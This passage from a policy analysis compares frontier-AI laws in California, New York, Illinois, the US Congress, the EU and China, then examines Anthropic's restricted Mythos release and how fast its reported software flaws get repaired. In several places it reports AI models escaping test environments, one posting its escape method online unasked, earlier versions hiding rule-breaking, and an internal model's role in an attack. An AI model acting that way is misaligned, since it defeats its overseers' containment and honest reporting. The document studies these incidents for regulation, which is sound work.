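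A subpoena can obtain answers that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to volunteer, but someone first has to know there is something to ask about. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and predicted that enforcement would therefore depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The prediction has held up well so far. A watchdog group raised the first case, and the companies themselves revealed the July incidents.

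*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It treats SB 53 mainly as a means of gathering evidence for later policy, and argues that early choices about how to apply the law will matter for years, including which companies it covers, how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs better evaluation of models and enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some contributors have a stake in the subject because they have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES.

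Singer and colleagues also write that the "trust but verify" approach gives government the power to check companies' claims. The text of SB 53 supports this only weakly. The Act requires companies to disclose information and penalizes them for lying, but it gives a state official who doubts a test result no right to repeat the test.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That speed is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it does little to justify leaving stolen weights and escaped agents out of the definition of an incident.

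### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, included the central rule of SB 1047. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. They removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

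The amended Act is still stricter than California's in some respects. It gives developers less time to report an incident and lets the state write more detailed rules without new legislation. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, adds a requirement for annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first in any state.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
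|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Filing on the developer's ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

All three states use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and none requires official approval before a release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison written before Illinois's governor signed SB 315, notes that Illinois has no system for licensing auditors. It also finds that the state laws generally define an incident by actual harm. If so, the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. An audit might have helped, because an auditor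 can ask how a company contains its agents before any agent escapes.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered subjects ranging from teacher training to frontier models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the two representatives later split the draft so that each part could go to a single committee. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July.

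The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps most of SB 53's structure, including a published framework and a report at deployment. However, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the framework. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours. Theft of weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was injured, so the July attack would very probably have qualified.

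Two of the bill's provisions deal directly with staged release. A developer that offers hosted access to a model and later publishes the weights must publish a second report if publishing the weights calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If a developer first gives a model to selected partners in confidence for security reasons, it may delay the public report until wider release, provided that the Under Secretary gets the report at once.

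The bill would require two levels of outside checking. Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. They would choose and pay the auditor, but could not make payment depend on the findings. Very large developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary.

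These organisations would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, by the standard that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it will correct any failings, and the verifier would give an opinion on its answer. The bill goes well beyond any state law, because a company could no longer comply just by keeping weak promises. But weighing benefits against a small chance of mass death leaves the verifier a great deal of discretion, and a developer could still launch a model between two reports.

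The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three states has this power under its frontier law. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable, and the developer could challenge it in court. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, prison. No other federal official, including the President, could use other powers to restrict a model on the same grounds. Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 could presumably continue.

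An emergency order would also apply to modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not bind someone who had independently downloaded the weights.

### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new obligations on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office told Saxena that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would become federal matters. Whether the Act covers obligations that already exist could be disputed, because it refers to "new" ones. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue under the federal Act.

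Earlier federal attempts to block state AI laws went further than the FRONTIER Act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, though an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act covers a narrower set of subjects but has no expiry date.

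The case for a single federal rule is reasonable, because a developer releases the same model in every state, and three sets of deadlines and filings add cost without making the model safer. In TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, however, Bonta said "the more watchdogs, the better" and complained that Congress was unwilling to pass protective laws. Congress's record supports the complaint, since none of the bills from the summer's package had reached the House floor when Saxena wrote in September.

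Replacing the state laws would strengthen oversight if the federal system worked as written, but states would lose their powers even if it did not. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. An administration that disliked the scheme could license nobody, and Illinois could not enforce its own audit requirement in the meantime. A clause keeping state laws in force until the federal checks had begun would remove most of this problem.

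In September, Obernolte hoped that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November and that a combined package would get a floor vote in December. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January.

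## Duties before release in the European Union and China

Before releasing a very capable model in the European Union, a developer must assess the model's dangers and report on them to the European Commission under the AI Act, but the developer decides whether to release it. In China, the authorities must accept a company's filing before it can open a generative AI service to the public. The checks for that filing mostly concern the content of the service's answers.

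### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their unusual abilities could seriously harm health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the EU.

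The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate a model that was trained with less computing if its abilities or impact are equivalent, which partly answers Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 would have missed small but dangerous models.

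A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it (the European Commission's *Article 52*). Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so this duty can arise months before the model is finished. A company planning a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations knows from the start that it will pass the threshold. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject this argument.

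The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, and document the results. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's "development, the placing on the market, or the use", according to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission expects developers to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

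Developers who publish a model's weights still have these duties. The Act's preamble lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market. Open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, but they lose that exemption if they pose systemic risk.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and a developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

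The developer first writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. In it, the developer must define levels of risk in measurable terms, state which levels it would accept and describe the safeguards it would use. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in established risk management, too, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses any particular danger. A developer that chooses its criteria afterwards can fit them to the result.

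**Risk assessment.** Next, the developer works out how the model could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. Almost none of the company frameworks graded by Stelling and colleagues described how to do this. The developer must normally bring in independent evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

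**Acceptance decision.** The developer compares the results with the risk levels in its framework, leaving a margin for error. The law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the developer may place the model on the market only if the risk is acceptable and will stay so after release. Otherwise, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

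The Code suggests staged release as one safeguard. A developer can keep the weights private at first, limit hosted access to vetted users, and widen that access as evidence comes in. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* treats Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos as the kind of measure the Code describes.

Before placing the model on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a model report describing the model, the tests and safeguards, and the developer's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version. Neither version needs the AI Office's approval.

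A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A theft of model weights must be reported even if nobody is hurt, which California's SB 53 does not require.

The Code comes much closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than the promises made in Washington and Seoul do, because the developer has to justify its decision to a body that can question and punish it. The Code's main weakness is that the developer chooses the level of risk it will accept. The AI Office can object that a framework is too lax, but the Code sets no common numerical limit for it to enforce.

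### Who signed

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, whose aim it supported. It called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts of the Code would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the Act does not mention levels of risk, safety margins or a 15-day grace period. But Meta must still assess and reduce systemic risk, and without the Code it is less certain what the Commission will accept as proof.

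### What the AI Office can demand

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use the Commission's formal powers, but it still prefers to begin with informal talks about compliance. It uses the powers when the talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

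The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model, with as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which is a sensible precaution because a developer that could read the test questions could prepare its next model for them.

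These terms are far better than those OpenAI gave GPT-4's outside testers. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require safeguards after an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, and it can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and includes refusing access to a model among the grounds for a fine. The limit for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, compared with California's limit of $1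 million per violation.

The Commission can act before a release only in an emergency. The July 2026 regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is both an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act by the developer. Developers must already reduce systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that releasing a plainly dangerous model with weak safeguards would itself be a breach. It would also have to know about the model in time. The early notification helps, but the model report may arrive only on launch day.

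### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were not simple, despite being titled "Simple request for information", and that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

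OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July escapes from test environments before making them public (Financial Express, *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*). Both later handed over documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *AI must remain under human direction*, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed in October that requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them. One question was whether the models ran in environments they could not escape.

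OpenAI had been less forthcoming about an earlier escape in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI never filed the report the Act required. The reporting duty was binding at the time, but nobody could yet fine a company for ignoring it.

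On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, says it is new for Brussels to mention a recall in connection with particular incidents. But no fine, withdrawal or recall under these powers had become public by early December 2026. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer could respond to a market restriction by saying it had shut down the model and was now using a different one. He suggested conditions on testing instead, such as no internet access until the developer has fixed the fault.

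The AI Office has the legal right to inspect a model as closely as the developer's own staff do, but it still has few people who could do so. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. It has since added 38 people in all. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Commission is building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Virkkunen announced in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the Commission wants to have more evaluation capacity working by 2027.

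Political pressure from the United States may also discourage the Commission from imposing a large fine. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences.

### Mythos and models withheld from Europe

All these powers apply only if the Act covers the model. Whether it covers a model became a practical question in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and European officials wanted access too. According to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*, by the time of a briefing in May the officials had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access in concrete terms, whereas OpenAI had offered its new model unprompted.

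In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the American government's permission, and the two sides negotiated for months over the type and scope of access. The White House then restricted foreign use of Anthropic's strongest models, which caused further delay. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the agreement did not cover the newer Mythos 5.1.

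The EU obtained this access by negotiation. ENISA's job is to help defend European networks, so its access does not amount to an evaluation by the AI Office. The AI Office has been able to compel Anthropic to cooperate only since August, and only if the Act applies to Mythos.

A model released only to chosen partners can still fall under the EU AI Act. Supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business counts as making it available there, even if it is free, so one European customer would probably be enough. The Act also applies to some AI systems run elsewhere if their output is used in the EU. CMS considers it unclear whether this would cover a model that is blocked in Europe but used from abroad to hack European software.

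A developer could also rely on the exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads the Act as regulating only models placed on the EU market. CMS thinks Anthropic could probably have used the exemption for Mythos, but this seems doubtful for partners who were using the model to fix working software, because they were benefiting from a product as well as helping to test it.

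The evidence is mixed on whether the EU AI Act covers models that never leave the company. The question matters in practice because an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains when a model built into its developer's own system counts as being on the market, and states that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. This supports coverage, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that what they keep in-house is out of scope. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds several ways to read the Act as covering internal use, but also objections based on its research exemptions.

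The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on whether the AI Office's powers reach models still in testing, because the Act is a product law designed around the moment of sale. The Commission's view makes sense for a model that later reaches the EU market, since the duty to assess the risks of "development" would otherwise mean little. It is much harder to defend for a model that its developer trains and uses only in California. A developer willing to give up European customers may therefore be able to avoid the Act, even though a hacker elsewhere could use the model against European targets.

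### China's filing system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and complete a filing. In practice, these requirements cover almost any public chatbot.

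The company first assesses its service or hires someone to do so. It then sends the assessment report, test questions, list of blocked keywords, rules for labelling training data and terms of service to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials examine these documents and test the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they send the file to the CAC's national office, which makes the final decision and publishes the service's name and number. The process works much like licensing, because a company cannot lawfully open its service without completing it, although the Chinese term means "filing".

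Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot was among the first to go through the process. Baidu released it in stages to different groups of users, and the government controlled the last stage. Baidu presented the chatbot in March 2023 and let in invited users, but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after the authorities had cleared a first group of services.

The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. These figures exclude products that simply connect to a model already on file. Such products need only a lighter registration with the local office.

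### What the Chinese tests measure

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out the tests since November 2025. Most of its content comes from a February 2024 technical document. It lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

| What the company checks | Minimum material | Result needed to pass |
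|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

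The last test is included because a model could pass the previous one by refusing to answer anything. Its questions cover subjects that a cautious company might prefer its chatbot to avoid, such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups.

These content-control tests measure how often a service produces text that the authorities consider unlawful or offensive. Some of this text, such as incitement to violence, would worry regulators anywhere. The tests do not measure whether a model can find a new software flaw or guide a novice through making a pathogen. The pass rates would also be poorly suited to testing for those abilities, because a service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults or false advertising, but even one useful answer about a biological weapon could be unacceptable, and an attacker with a universal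 jailbreak would not choose questions at random.

China's 2024 document advised companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no tests for these behaviors. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the spread of weapons knowledge at greater length, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

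The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public in China and do not mention model weights. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. On the most natural reading, a Chinese company can therefore publish a model for download without completing the filing, which it needs only if it offers a chatbot or hosted access in China. Another company that downloads the model and builds a public service on it in China must itself file or register. These rules protect Chinese users of the hosted service from forbidden content, but they do not stop someone abroad from fine-tuning the weights for hacking.

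### Who decides, and on what evidence

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Training a model above the threshold, then placing it on the EU market | Offering a generative service to the public in mainland China |
| Publishing weights | Covered | Apparently not covered by itself |
| Who decides on release | The developer, unless the Commission intervenes | The CAC |
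| Main evidence | Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards, with reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable | Samples of training data and answers, with pass rates |
| Must release wait for approval? | No, only for the developer's own assessment | Yes |
| Powers after release | Information requests, evaluations, fines, withdrawal or recall | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws |

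China's experience shows that a government can check hundreds of services before they open without halting its AI industry. It is weaker evidence that approval would work for models with dangerous abilities. The CAC can check a sample of answers against a list of forbidden subjects, and a disputed case harms few people. An official asked to approve a model that might help with a cyberattack would have to judge uncertain test results, the strength of safeguards and what rival models already offer. The EU asks for evidence on those questions but leaves the first judgement to the company that wants to sell the model.

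The difference matters most for models with open weights. The Chinese standard would not have measured the hacking skill of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. Under the EU's rules, Zhipu AI had to notify the Commission and give it an assessment of hacking risk if the model's training passed 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could fine the company for failing to do so, but an order to withdraw the model would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

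## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It offered the model only to about 50 organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic noted in the model's system card that its safety framework did not require this restriction, so the company could have lifted it without breaking its own rules.

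### The tests behind the decision

Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before. The staff found that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and then write exploits, which are programs that attack through such flaws. Before the launch, a draft announcement leaked through a badly configured website. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft included a warning that coming models would far outpace defenders.

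Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, which *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls one of the main reasons for the restricted release. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. The Firefox result should be discounted somewhat because, in the system card's version of the test, the browser lacked some of its usual defences and almost every success used the same two flaws.

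The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model too. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all the steps, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say how the model would do against strong defences.

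A public body with nothing to sell reached much the same view as the developer, which is good evidence that the danger was real. It does not settle whether withholding the model was the right response. Anthropic could have added filters against hacking and offered the model to everyone, but it thought no company yet had strong enough filters.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme for the chosen organisations Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to search their code for flaws, test finished programs, secure devices and stage practice attacks on their own systems.

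Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Partners had only hosted access to the model. Classifiers monitored three kinds of use: work that is almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; risky work with some honest uses, such as writing exploits; and everyday security work, such as finding flaws. The classifiers didn't block any of these uses, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. Anthropic therefore relied on choosing trustworthy partners and detecting any misuse.

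The 244-page system card was Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling generally. California's SB 53 probably required some of its contents, since restricted release counts as deployment. But Anthropic disclosed a good deal that reflected badly on the model. In one test, researchers told an earlier version to escape from a sealed computer and send a message to the person running the experiment. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In rare cases, earlier versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest risk from misbehavior, because a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong and people supervise it less closely.

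Outsiders had much less information about the software flaws themselves. Carlini and colleagues could describe few of them because more than 99% were still unrepaired. Instead, they published hashes (digital fingerprints) of their reports, so that anyone can later check that Anthropic has not changed them. In June, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on the security blog Schneier on Security, criticized the company for still asking people to trust it. The criticism is fair, because a hash can prove that Anthropic had written a report but not that the flaw it describes is real or serious. But publishing the details before the flaws were repaired would have revealed them to attackers.

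### From partners to applicants

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. This was sensible, because an intruder might get hold of the model through any new partner. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's ENISA were among those given access. The European Commission confirmed ENISA's access only in September.

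In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had the safeguards needed for general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, alongside the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had considered no safeguards sufficient less than three months before. The new safeguards were presumably almost finished on 2 June, so the earlier statement gave partners a poor idea of how long their advantage would last. An American export order soon interrupted access to both models.

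Since October, security teams have applied through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access for different kinds of work. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access level. The current restricted model is Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams can apply for it through that programme and life scientists through a separate one. Anthropic decides who qualifies and, by default, keeps users' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to check for misuse. The starting price is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

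Vetting now mainly determines which safeguards apply to a customer. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5, another public model, without safeguards, it beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on two of Anthropic's hacking tests, scoring 67.6% against 61.7% on one and 81.3% against 78.3% on the other. The public had no access to the dangerous hacking skill in April, but by autumn anyone could buy products that had it, with filters restricting its use.

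### How much a head start can repair

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare them with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. The dangerous period is the transition, when attackers may be quicker to use the new models. A restricted release is supposed to give defenders a head start.

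Giving selected defenders early access works only if maintainers publish repairs before attackers get a similar model, and users install them. A repair that nobody installs can make matters worse, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could also write exploits for publicly known flaws that many users had not yet patched.

If maintainers repair a steady number of flaws each week, the share they repair during the head start is that number times the weeks available, divided by the total number of flaws. Anthropic's public dashboard, which covers only open-source software, gives a rough idea of the rate. On 22 May it listed 97 repairs among 1,596 reported flaws, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 repairs among 5,087. Over those 23 weeks, maintainers repaired about 23 flaws a week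 while the number reported rose by about 150 a week, so the backlog grew.

Suppose that maintainers receive 5,000 valid reports on the first day. The table gives the share they would repair before rivals caught up.

| Repairs per week | After 18 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, about the actual rate | 8% | 12% | 24% |
| 100 | 36% | 52% | 100% |
| 200 | 72% | 100% | 100% |

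In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came out sooner, about four months after Glasswing began, and nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits. The 18-week column is therefore the closest to what happened with browser exploits, though the UK institute found a longer lag on simulated networks. At the actual rate, three quarters of the flaws would still have been open even after a full year.

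The calculation counts all flaws equally, which probably makes the head start look less useful than it was. By late May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%), compared with 6% of all reported flaws. If they keep repairing the most serious flaws first, the risk will fall faster than the number of unrepaired flaws.

Doubling the repair rate achieves as much as doubling the delay, and Anthropic has more influence over repairs than over when its rivals catch up. It recognised this early, writing in its first progress report that people could no longer check, report and repair flaws as fast as the model found them, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It put the average time to repair a serious flaw at two weeks. That may understate the time needed, because the average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already repaired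 six weeks into the project, and most of the others were still waiting.

### What the November count misses

The harshest assessment of Glasswing, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), uses a much lower number of repairs. It counted just 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they received. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its September analysis with an advertisement for its products, but it took its numbers from Anthropic.

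The figure of 217 is too low even for open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of numbers, explains that the 217 are part of the 629 repairs on Anthropic's dashboard, which also counts repairs by maintainers who never answered the report. Counting all 629 raises the share to about 12%. VulnCheck also emphasized that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the dashboard's count at 421 in September, so the dashboard had gained 208. Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's reports, had noticed the mismatch and suspected careless record-keeping. Anthropic could have avoided much of this argument by publishing one consistent count.

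Neither number includes what partners repaired in their own products, which may be the larger part of Glasswing's effect. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the entire ledger lists as fixed. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic reported that the partners together had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, but it did not publish how many they had repaired. Companies can usually fix flaws faster than volunteers because they control their own code. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a tool that ran on the public model Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws. This suggests that companies can use a head start well, but it also shows how much they could repair without a restricted model.

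Other parts of the record make Glasswing look better than it was:

- **Duplicates.** The ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates of others and 419 as withdrawn. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates from its totals in November, which makes growth over time harder to measure.
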